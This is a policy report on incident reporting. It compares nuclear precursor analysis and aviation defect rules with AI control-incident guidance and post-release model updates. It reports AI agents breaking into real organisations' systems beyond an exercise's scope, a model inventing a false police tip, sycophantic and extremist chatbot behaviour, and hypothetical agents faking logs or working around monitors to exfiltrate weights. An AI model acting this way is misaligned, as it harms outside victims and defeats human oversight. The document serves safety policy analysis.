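A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which started when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks, has the highest score. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC estimated a 39% chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much equipment.

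### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a false signal reduced the supply of water to a steam generator at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened and closed several times and then stuck open, so coolant escaped. Pressure fell, but the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure, rose. The operators apparently relied on the water level and interfered with the emergency pumps that were injecting water.

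The event had no serious consequences, partly through luck. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and staff closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, according to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactors at both plants. This time the reactor was near full power. A control-room light showed that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. The pressurizer again seemed too full, so they cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

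Coolant escaped for more than two hours and left much of the core uncovered. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the metal casing had failed on around 90% of the fuel rods. It concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

The events at Davis-Besse were no secret. The NRC's records contain an event report from the plant, and both the NRC and Babcock & Wilcox investigated. Several people then recognised the danger:

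- In November 1977 Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, suggested warning customers. Devanney, in *A Little Background*, a personal newsletter, writes that the department responsible for operator training dismissed the idea. One of its staff replied that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had turned out well.
- In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake.
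- A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox called for more precise instructions to operators 13 months before the accident. The Kemeny Commission found that this warning "fell between the cracks" and could have prevented the accident if the company had acted on it.
- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed the combination of rising water level and falling pressure. His analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety.

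Nobody passed the lesson on to the companies that ran the plants. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the manufacturer hadn't told its customers about those failures either.

Babcock & Wilcox's licensing manager, James Taylor, confirmed to the Kemeny Commission that the company had reporting duties. But a stricter duty to tell the NRC would probably have made little difference, because the NRC already knew about the Davis-Besse incident. The operators at Three Mile Island needed someone to analyse the report, work out what would have happened at full power, and send them the conclusion. One Babcock & Wilcox engineer had worked this out, and wrote in an internal memo that at full power it was "perhaps" probable that the core would have been uncovered, with possible damage to the fuel.

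The NRC set up the precursor programme in the summer of 1979, partly in response to the accident. Its analysts later scored the Davis-Besse event at 1 in 1,000, which is only just enough for a significant precursor and about 400 times lower than the score for the Browns Ferry fire. Davis-Besse would not be near the top of a list of 1970s events ranked by score alone. The score measures how close an event came to core damage, not how likely other plants are to repeat the same mistake in worse conditions.

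The scores were more informative when combined. Sattison reports that analysts used 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 to estimate that severe core damage would occur about 2.3 times in every 1,000 years of reactor operation. American reactors had run for just over 400 years in total by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, so the estimate implied about one such accident by then. However, the analysts did not predict the accident, because they published the estimate in 1982, after it had happened.

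### The accident triangle

A popular idea in workplace safety is that minor accidents occur in a fixed ratio to major ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed in 1931 that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed a much larger set of industrial accident reports and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for every serious injury. Drawn as layers, the numbers form a triangle with the rare, severe accidents at the top. Wei and Heim cite a claim that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. This figure resembles Heinrich's and may derive from it.

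If the ratio of minor to major accidents were fixed, a regulator could estimate the risk of a disaster by counting minor accidents, and each one would be as useful as any other for that estimate. A company that halved its minor accidents would also halve its major ones.

There are good reasons to doubt this. Heinrich's and Bird's ratios of minor to major injuries differ by a factor of about three, which suggests that the ratio depends on the industry and on how people classify accidents. Later researchers could not find Heinrich's original records to check his figure. More importantly, minor and major accidents often have different causes. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on personal injuries, but preventing slips and falls did not stop workers from overfilling a tower with flammable liquid in 2005, which led to an explosion that killed 15 people.

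The NRC's counts do not form a reliable triangle either, and they give no support to a constant ratio between severity bands. For 1996, Sattison reports 7 precursors in the mildest of five bands, 4 in the next, then 2, then 1, and none in the most severe. In 1991 the counts were 6, 8, 13, 1 and 0, so the middle band was the largest. This evidence is limited because the counts are small and the bands measure the probability of damage, not actual damage. Sattison also warns that changes in how the NRC selected and modelled events make it unsafe to infer overall trends from the reports.

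We can learn about a serious accident from a milder event if the two share a mechanism. The events at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island involved the same kind of valve, the same misleading water level and the same mistake by the operators. One way to look for a shared mechanism is to ask what else would have had to go wrong for the milder event to become serious. At Davis-Besse, it would have taken a higher power level and a slower response, both of which were likely at another plant.

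The same reasoning applies to AI. A regulator learns little about whether an agent could copy its own weights out of the company from repeated cases of agents filling in web forms by mistake. It learns more from a single case of an agent faking its activity logs, because an agent would probably have to evade monitoring to copy its weights unnoticed. To tell these cases apart, the regulator needs to know how each event happened, not only the date and the damage.

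### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA said the practices were meant particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The research model in the Hugging Face breach was an agent of this kind. The agents need not be superhuman, although the agencies call AI "super intelligence" (SI). They use the term because a recent executive order tells federal bodies to do so in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

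The National Law Review sets out the two main definitions:

- In an *SI control incident*, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.
- An *SI control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

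Neither definition mentions damage. If an agent breaks out of its test environment and does nothing else, that is a control incident, though most people would call it a near miss because nobody was harmed. A control near-miss happens one step earlier. For example, an agent might start to use an unguarded internet connection, but a monitor shuts the agent down before it gets out.

Besides hacking, the agencies' examples include an agent that operates physical machinery or makes payments without authorisation, contacts outsiders, or exploits a weakness that a human introduced by mistake.

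### "Uninstructed" and the exclusion of adversarial prompts

The agencies treat an action as uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and actions caused by a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that someone planted in the model.

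The exclusion makes sense because when a criminal tricks an agent into stealing a file, the main problem is the criminal and the usual methods of cybersecurity apply, whereas an agent that steals the file unprompted is a problem for its developer. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its general incident guidance, possibly with separate parts for cyberattacks involving AI and for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Events that fall outside the definition of a control incident may therefore still get federal guidance.

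An executive of Mitiga, which sells security services, argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the exclusion is one of two gaps in the guidance. The other is that the agencies' list of things to monitor omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial interest in such monitoring, but he is right that the victim of a break-in suffers the same loss whether or not somebody tricked the agent.

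Excluding "instructed" events also discards some useful precursors. If an attacker's prompt sends an agent through a hole in a test environment, an agent acting on its own could use the same hole. A developer that set the event aside would learn nothing about the hole. The developer may also be unable to tell at first whether anyone prompted the agent, so it would have to investigate before it knew whether the event was a control incident.

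Messages between agents raise a further problem, since many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging them. If an agent that urges others to attack counted as an adversarial source, the agents that followed it would have acted on instructions. The agencies probably don't intend this reading, since the definition covers incidents with more than one agent, but the wording allows it.

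### What the agencies ask organisations to report

Three of the ten practices concern reporting. Organisations should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those whose systems it only passed through to reach its target. In the Hugging Face case, that would include Modal's customer, whose program the agents used. Organisations should also give the victims' security staff a timeline and transcripts of what the agent did.

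Voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA, which come after any reports the law requires, should focus on the agent's unauthorised actions and the explanation for them, not just on which systems it got into. The Vanguard USA adds that the agencies want organisations to inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

The request for an explanation improves on the brief reports that the state laws require. The agencies also recommend keeping the model's weights, its intermediate versions and logs that nobody can alter, and checking whether similar agents had the same failure. These practices should help organisations to provide the explanation, because they produce the kind of evidence an analyst needs to find the mechanism.

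These recommendations are voluntary. Davis-Besse also shows that a report does little good unless the recipient passes the lesson on. The agencies recommend sharing lessons with other developers, evaluation companies and infrastructure providers, but they leave the sharing to the organisation that had the incident.

### Two cases from 2026

It is hard to say whether "uninstructed" describes what happened in Anthropic's tests in an outside company's environment. Anthropic had told its models to attack targets in an exercise that was supposed to be offline, but the models attacked real organisations instead.

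On balance, both break-ins qualify as control incidents, unless the instructions themselves had pointed a model to the real target. Anthropic could argue that the models followed its instructions and that the mistake was a human one. This argument fails for Claude Opus 4.7, which carried on after noting that the system was real. Nobody had instructed it to break into a real company's database. The argument is more plausible for the research model that stopped when it concluded that its target was real. But that model had already gone outside the exercise's intended scope, and the agencies list the exploitation of human error as an example of a control incident. The definition does not depend on what the agent believed.

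The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify. The form was open to the public, so the model did not have to bypass any security measure. If it broke a rule, it was an implicit one against sending false information to real people. The agencies' examples include unauthorised communication with outsiders, which would cover the tip unless Anthropic had meant the model to submit forms as part of its example tasks. In that case, the communication was authorised, even if the lie was not. It is also debatable whether a message that went straight to spam was a "significant" action.

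The tip was probably a control incident, because Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted its model to invent a witness in a murder case. But an outsider cannot be sure without knowing the model's instructions and limits. The agencies recommend that operators define each agent's boundaries and scope of action. A written record of these, made before the test, would settle many such disputes and make it harder for a developer to decide afterwards that an embarrassing action had been within scope.

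The EU and state laws did not clearly require a report in either case, but the definition of a control incident easily covers one case and, on a reasonable reading, the other.

### Can an AI precursor have a probability?

A regulator that received thousands of reports of control incidents would want to rank them, as the NRC does. The obvious counterpart to the CCDP is the probability of a catastrophe given the incident, but nobody can currently calculate that reliably.

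One obstacle is deciding what counts as the catastrophe. Core damage is a physical state that engineers can confirm. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. It is unclear how bad the consequences must be. The Hugging Face breach arguably already qualifies, which would make it the accident rather than a precursor.

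A precursor programme also needs mature risk assessment, according to Sattison, because analysts must be confident that they have identified the possible accident sequences. The first full risk study of American reactors appeared in 1975, four years before their precursor programme began. There is no accepted account of the steps by which an escaped AI agent could cause a catastrophe, or of the safeguards that could stop it at each step.

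Even with a map, the failure rates would be hard to estimate. A plant tests its generators regularly, so engineers know roughly how often they fail, and they can allow for common causes such as a flood that disables two at once. An AI agent, unlike a generator, may learn about its monitors and work around several of them. The October guidance tells operators to assume that a model's output might contain an attack on the monitor reading it. If the safeguards can fail together like this, multiplying their separate failure rates will greatly understate the risk.

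Incidents are also hard to reproduce, because an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions. Participants in a NIST workshop raised this as a problem for investigators, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. But the variation can be useful for estimating probabilities. A developer can restart an agent many times from the moment before it escaped and count how often it escapes again, which nobody can do with a fault on a real reactor.

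Suppose a developer does this in a sealed copy of the environment. In 50 of 1,000 runs the agent goes on to steal credentials, and the company's monitor misses 10 of the 50 thefts. The chance of an undetected theft, given the escape, is then about 1%. This conditional probability covers only part of the path, since it leaves out how likely the stolen credentials are to lead to a catastrophe. It might also be wrong if the agent can tell that it is in a copy, and the developer would have to repeat the measurement for each new model.

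Under California's deception clause, a developer has to decide whether an event demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This requires something like a ΔCDP, which compares the risk with the fault to the risk without it, but developers have no agreed figure for either risk.

The nuclear programme also began with imprecise figures. Its first models treated all reactors of the same basic type alike and covered only four kinds of initial fault. Analysts did not have detailed models of individual plants until 1994. Sattison reports that in 1990 they identified 28 precursors and left unmeasured another 53 events that might have been significant, because these were impractical to analyse or there was too little information about them. An AI regulator could start similarly by recording how each control incident happened and which safeguards were still working when it ended, and by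 assigning numbers only to the steps that someone has tested.

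## Updates, repairs and other changes after release

Developers keep changing AI systems after releasing them. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in the year after launch, all under the same name. Each change can introduce a fault that pre-release tests could not have found, and rules designed for the release of new models may not cover the change.

### What counts as maintenance

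Maintenance is any change to an AI system after release, whether the developer or someone else makes it. It includes:

- new weights, from further training or from fine-tuning (extra training on a smaller, selected set of data);
- a new system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives ahead of a user's message;
- changed safeguards, such as the classifiers that screen requests and answers;
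- new tools, for example access to a user's email;
- repairs to the servers, chips and code that run the model;
- a rollback, which restores an earlier version.

Many of these changes do not alter the model's weights, so the law does not treat the result as a new model, even though users may get a very different service. In June 2026, days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic changed a safeguard that had been passing some requests about building advanced AI to a less capable model without telling users. Fortune (2026) reports that the company kept redirecting these requests but made the switch visible to users.

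### Four faulty updates

In April 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-4o and made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users in a small trial liked it.

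The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday user feedback and internal monitoring had revealed the problem. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback, which took about a day. Users had the faulty model for up to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

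In July 2025, the chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and echoed extremist posts for 16 hours before xAI disabled it. Grok's weights had not changed, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) relays the company's explanation that an update late on 7 July to code around the chatbot had brought back some obsolete instructions. One was not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that xAI noticed the problem the next morning and credited users of the social network X with helping to identify it.

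xAI described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The obsolete code may not be the whole explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

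Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the company's infrastructure in August and September 2025. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. A separate misconfiguration occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

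The remaining fault came from a repair. Since December 2024 Anthropic had used a workaround for a bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next word. In late August its engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August. Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic deployed a fix for the misrouted requests on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

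Much the same happened in 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to three changes to the product:

- from 4 March to 7 April, the tool by default put less effort into reasoning;
- from 26 March to 10 April, a bug made it lose track of its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour;
- from 16 to 20 April, an instruction to be brief lowered its score on one evaluation by 3%.

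Anthropic says users made it possible to find and fix the faults. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company's own staff were using different versions of the tool from the public one. It also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that the tool was editing code sooner and doing less research first. Fortune (2026) reported in April that security professionals had warned of dangerously degraded code, which could affect people who never use Claude. The known damage is limited to worse code, wasted time and cancelled subscriptions.

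Updates that work as intended can also distress users. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two major updates. One removed erotic role-play from Replika, a companion app, after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The other replaced ChatGPT's model with the less effusive GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026). Some users wrote of depression or suicide. The study cannot show how many people were harmed, because it measured language rather than diagnoses and Reddit users are not typical. Because neither update was a malfunction, a duty to report only malfunctions would not cover any harm they caused.

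### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

Users noticed the faulty updates because the answers got worse. They would be much less likely to notice a missing safeguard, since the system would seem to work normally. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

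Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and nearly all the others came from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that other faults of this kind had become more likely.

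Anthropic publicly disclosed the gap in one of its periodic risk reports on 14 August 2026, about four months after the gap closed. Nobody was hurt, so on the published facts it was neither a serious incident in the EU nor a critical safety incident in California. Nuclear regulators would probably count a similar gap at a plant as a precursor, but the AI laws have no equivalent category.

### Whether the faulty updates were reportable

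No AI incident-reporting duty seems to have covered the four faulty updates either. OpenAI withdrew its update in April 2025 and xAI disabled Grok that July, before either the EU's duty for general-purpose models or California's SB 53 applied. Anthropic's infrastructure faults began three days after the EU duty took effect, but the AI Act gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then, such as Sonnet 4. Both laws were in force during the Claude Code faults, but those faults did not cause the kinds of harm that either law lists.

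Under today's rules the answer could differ for an update like GPT-4o's. If such an update contributed to a user's suicide, the EU definition would probably cover the death, because it includes indirect causes. The provider would first have to learn of the death and connect it to the model, which is difficult when the harm develops over weeks of private conversation. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI faces at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, but cautions that the reported associations do not prove that the chatbot caused the deaths. The allegations concern GPT-4o in general, not just the five days of the April update. SB 53 would not normally cover such a suicide, because it would not involve stolen weights, a loss of control or a catastrophe.

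A repeat of the Grok episode might qualify in the EU as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition refers to the malfunctioning of an AI system, so it would not matter that the weights were unchanged. However, the duty falls on the model's provider, and xAI could argue that the fault was in the chatbot's code. That argument is weak for a company that makes both the model and the chatbot, but it would be much stronger for a model provider whose customer had written the faulty instructions.

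### Documenting a change and reporting a failure

Laws that regulate changes mostly require a company to assess or document the change, usually before or when making it. A duty to report a failure is separate and begins only when something goes wrong.

| Rules | Duty when a company changes the system | Duty when the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reassess the system after a "substantial modification" | Report serious incidents |
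| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Keep documentation up to date; no new model if the original provider makes the change | Report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model | Report critical safety incidents |
| US medical device rules | Seek authorisation for significant changes, or follow a plan that the FDA has already authorised | Report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions |

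For high-risk systems, the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The Commission is still preparing guidelines on the term, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. Providers of high-risk systems must also carry out post-market monitoring by collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life. This might have exposed Anthropic's faults earlier, but a general chatbot or programming tool is not normally a high-risk system.

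Article 73 of the AI Act limits how a provider may change a system after a serious incident, which could complicate an emergency repair. A provider that rewrites its system within days, as xAI did, would be wise to keep a copy of the faulty version.

Under the Commission's lifecycle view, changes by the original provider never create a new general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. The provider's duty to report incidents continues through every update, so an update does not have to create a new model to be covered. The lifecycle view presumably also lets an older model keep its exemption until August 2027, however often its developer retrains it.

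SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a substantially modified frontier model. According to Goodwin (2025), another law firm, the report includes the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report, and explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. OpenAI expected its April update to be subtle, so it might well have decided that no report was necessary. Even a full report would have described the model as OpenAI understood it at launch, before it knew about the fault.

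The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices get certain changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under its December 2024 guidance, the maker should describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that analyses X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the maker can retrain the software without a new application. The AI Act similarly exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider planned them in its first one.

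The plan must address how the changes affect the device, both individually and together. GPT-4o's update needed this kind of check. Even a manufacturer that follows its plan exactly must still report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused.

### Open-weight models that someone else has altered

Anyone can download, alter and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. Suppose a company trains such a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. A programmer fine-tunes a copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A hosting firm offers the altered copy online, and a user in the EU is seriously injured after following its advice.

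The user would know about the injury but perhaps not which model gave the advice. The hosting firm would hold any logs. The programmer and the original developer would receive no data from the service, and neither could roll it back. Participants in a NIST workshop called for contracts that require suppliers to notify customers of incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. Such contracts would help less here, since people can download a model without dealing with its developer beyond accepting a licence.

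In the EU, the programmer would probably have no duty to report. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change makes a significant difference to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. In this example the threshold is 2 × 10^25 operations, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. If the programmer could not find out or estimate how much computing power the original took, the threshold would be a third of 10^25 operations, according to the law firm Freshfields, and removing refusals would still take far less.

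The test measures the compute used for a change, which is a poor guide to its danger. The programmer would have a good defence, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional cases, specifically above the threshold. But CMS calls the threshold indicative, and one could argue that removing safeguards significantly increases systemic risk however little compute it takes. A modifier who did cross the threshold would take on all the duties for models with systemic risk, including incident reporting, according to EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

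The original developer remains a provider, and publishing the weights does not exempt a model with systemic risk. The developer could object that the programmer's changes caused the injury, but the definition includes indirect causes, so it would be safer to report. It could do so only after learning of the injury, perhaps from the press. The hosting firm, which has the best evidence, would have no duty under the Act's incident rules unless the service was a high-risk system.

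Leaving aside where the injury happened, California's definition fits the case even less well. The model is below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Even for a larger model, the clause on tampering with weights covers only unauthorised changes, and an open licence usually permits users to make changes. The clause on loss of control would hardly apply either, because the developer never controlled the copy involved. The remaining clause, on catastrophic risk, would not cover a single injury. The hosting firm or the user could still send a report through the state's public portal, but the law would not require it.

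## Sectors whose duties stop at certain phases

Reporting duties in older industries also leave gaps. Aviation and commercial spaceflight define a reportable accident partly by the phase in which it happens, while the US chemical industry's main duty applies in every phase but only after serious harm. The importance of a gap depends largely on whether another duty covers it, and aviation has several such duties while spaceflight has few.

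### What counts as an aircraft accident

An aircraft operator in the US must immediately report an accident to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* defines an accident as an occurrence that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft, and that takes place between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time all such people have got off. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, uses the same window in its standards. So do individual countries, such as Singapore in its Ministry of Transport's *Definition of aviation accident serious incident and incident*.

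If a baggage truck tears a hole in an airliner while passengers are taking their seats, that probably counts as an accident, but the same damage to an empty airliner overnight doesn't, because nobody had boarded.

In aviation, the period when the reporting duty applies depends on what people are doing with the aircraft, not on whether the manufacturer has sold it. If a prototype crashes on a test flight with pilots aboard, the operator must report it like any other crash. A similar duty for AI might begin when a developer connects an agent to outside tools, whether or not it has released the model.

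An event involving an unmanned aircraft can count as an accident only between the time someone activates the system to fly and the time someone deactivates it at the end of the mission. Damage to the aircraft alone counts only if the aircraft has an airworthiness certificate, so an uncertified drone crashing in an empty field does not count as an accident. Its operator would still have to notify the NTSB if the flight controls had failed, because flight control failure is on a separate list of serious incidents.

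The list makes some near misses reportable, including landing on a taxiway, losing more than half of the cockpit displays, and having to act immediately to avoid another aircraft on the runway. The operator must notify the NTSB of these events at once, but has to file a written report only if the NTSB asks for one. After an accident, the operator must file a written report within 10 days. The Frontier Model Forum objects to mandatory near-miss reporting on the grounds that authorities would miss important signals among the many reports. That objection is weaker when the duty covers only a short list of recognisable events.

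### Defects found on the ground

The accident rule leaves out most of production and maintenance. Separate duties to report to the FAA cover much of this gap.

| Phase | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, before the product leaves the factory's quality system | No general duty to report a defect that has not yet caused a failure | – | – |
| After the product leaves the quality system | The manufacturer, under 14 CFR 21.3 | Defects that could cause a listed occurrence, such as a fire or an engine failure | 24 hours after the manufacturer determines this |
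| Flight, including test flights | The operator, under 49 CFR 830 | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Immediately |
| Airline service, including maintenance | The airline, under 14 CFR 121.703 | Listed failures, and any other defect that the airline thinks may endanger an aircraft | 96 hours after the end of the daily reporting period |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* requires a manufacturer that holds the certificate for a design to report any failure or defect that has resulted in one of 13 listed occurrences. It does not limit this duty to any phase. If a defect could cause such an occurrence but has not yet done so, the manufacturer must report it only once the product "has left its quality system". A company that does not yet hold a certificate for its prototype has neither duty, although the accident rule still applies to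 its test flights.

A manufacturer that wants early approval for a new aircraft to make long flights far from an alternative airport must report a wider range of problems than usual. This duty covers the first 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide, when operators have the least experience with the product. The problems include unplanned engine removals caused by a condition that could lead to a listed occurrence, even if mechanics found the condition on the ground. For twin-engine aircraft, the duty continues until the rate of engine shutdowns in flight is low enough and the FAA considers it stable.

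Airlines have the broadest duty. The FAA's *Service difficulty reports* lists 17 kinds of failure, many of which count only between take-off and touchdown. Others, such as excessive corrosion or an exit door that doesn't work in a maintenance test, can be found in a hangar. Airlines must also report any other defect that "occurs or is detected at any time" if they think it has endangered an aircraft or may do so. They cannot hold back a report until they have all the information. The report must give the stage at which the incident occurred, and inspection is one of the options. The OECD's form for AI incidents has no field for the stage.

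These duties overlap, but the regulations limit duplication. A manufacturer need not report a failure under 21.3 if someone has already reported it to the FAA or the NTSB. Repair stations have their own duty, which the FAA clarified in *Repair Stations* (2003). Wei and Heim count at least eight further voluntary programmes for pilots, mechanics, controllers and other staff. They also cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's systems. Most reports came through one channel, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere.

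Wide coverage does not guarantee useful data. The FAA collects airlines' reports centrally to monitor the safety of aircraft in service, according to *Aviation Safety (AVS) Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2024), but it has also written that poor data integrity prevents it, manufacturers and airlines from accurately detecting trends. Reporting deadlines can also be unclear during maintenance. *FAA Issues InFO on Service Difficulty Reports*, from the repair-station trade association ARSA, describes guidance that the FAA issued in 2012 because the rule did not specify when airlines should report defects discovered during scheduled maintenance lasting more than 72 hours.

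The EU puts most of its aviation reporting duties into one law, Regulation 376/2014. It requires reports of events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, whether or not anyone was hurt, and it covers flight, maintenance, air traffic control, airports and ground handling. People in listed roles, including those who design, build and repair aircraft, have 72 hours to report an event to their organisation or the authority. The organisation then has 72 hours to notify the authority. For manufacturing, though, the EU's list of reportable events refers to products that a factory has released with potentially unsafe deviations from the design. In both the EU and the US, a fault that the factory catches and corrects before release generally isn't reported to anyone beyond the manufacturer and its auditors.

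### The Alaska Airlines door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel came off the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries and nobody was seriously injured, so the event qualified as an accident because of the damage to the aircraft.

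NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the fault to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. On 1 September 2023, Boeing asked its supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, to repair five damaged rivets beside the plug. A Spirit contractor recorded on 6 September that he had replaced them, but Boeing's inspectors found the rivets "just painted over". Spirit later said he had confused the aircraft with another. The dispute went up through three levels of Boeing management. On 17 September, someone noted in the tracking system that staff would have to write a removal record before removing anything.

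The next morning, workers took out the four bolts that held the plug in place and opened it. Nobody created the removal record that would have triggered an inspection when the plug went back. The door team's most experienced member was on leave. On the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team was on duty, someone closed the plug without the bolts. A photograph that staff sent one another at about 18:39 shows three places where hardware was missing. On 20 September, an inspector signed off the rivet job after checking the paperwork, which did not require her to look at the aircraft. By then, wall panels covered the plug.

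The plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch over the aircraft's next 154 flights, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing* (2025). A routine preflight inspection would not have revealed the movement. Warning lights for the pressurisation system had come on before the accident, but the NTSB found no evidence that they were connected with the plug.

On these facts, none of the defect-reporting duties would have produced a warning about this aircraft. While the aircraft was in the factory, Boeing had to control defects through its own quality system. After it left, Boeing had to report a dangerous defect only if it determined that one existed, and without a removal record its quality staff had little reason to look. Alaska Airlines would have had to report the missing bolts under the "at any time" clause if its mechanics had noticed they were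 missing, but a wall panel covered the place where they belonged. The duty to report an accident began only when the plug came off.

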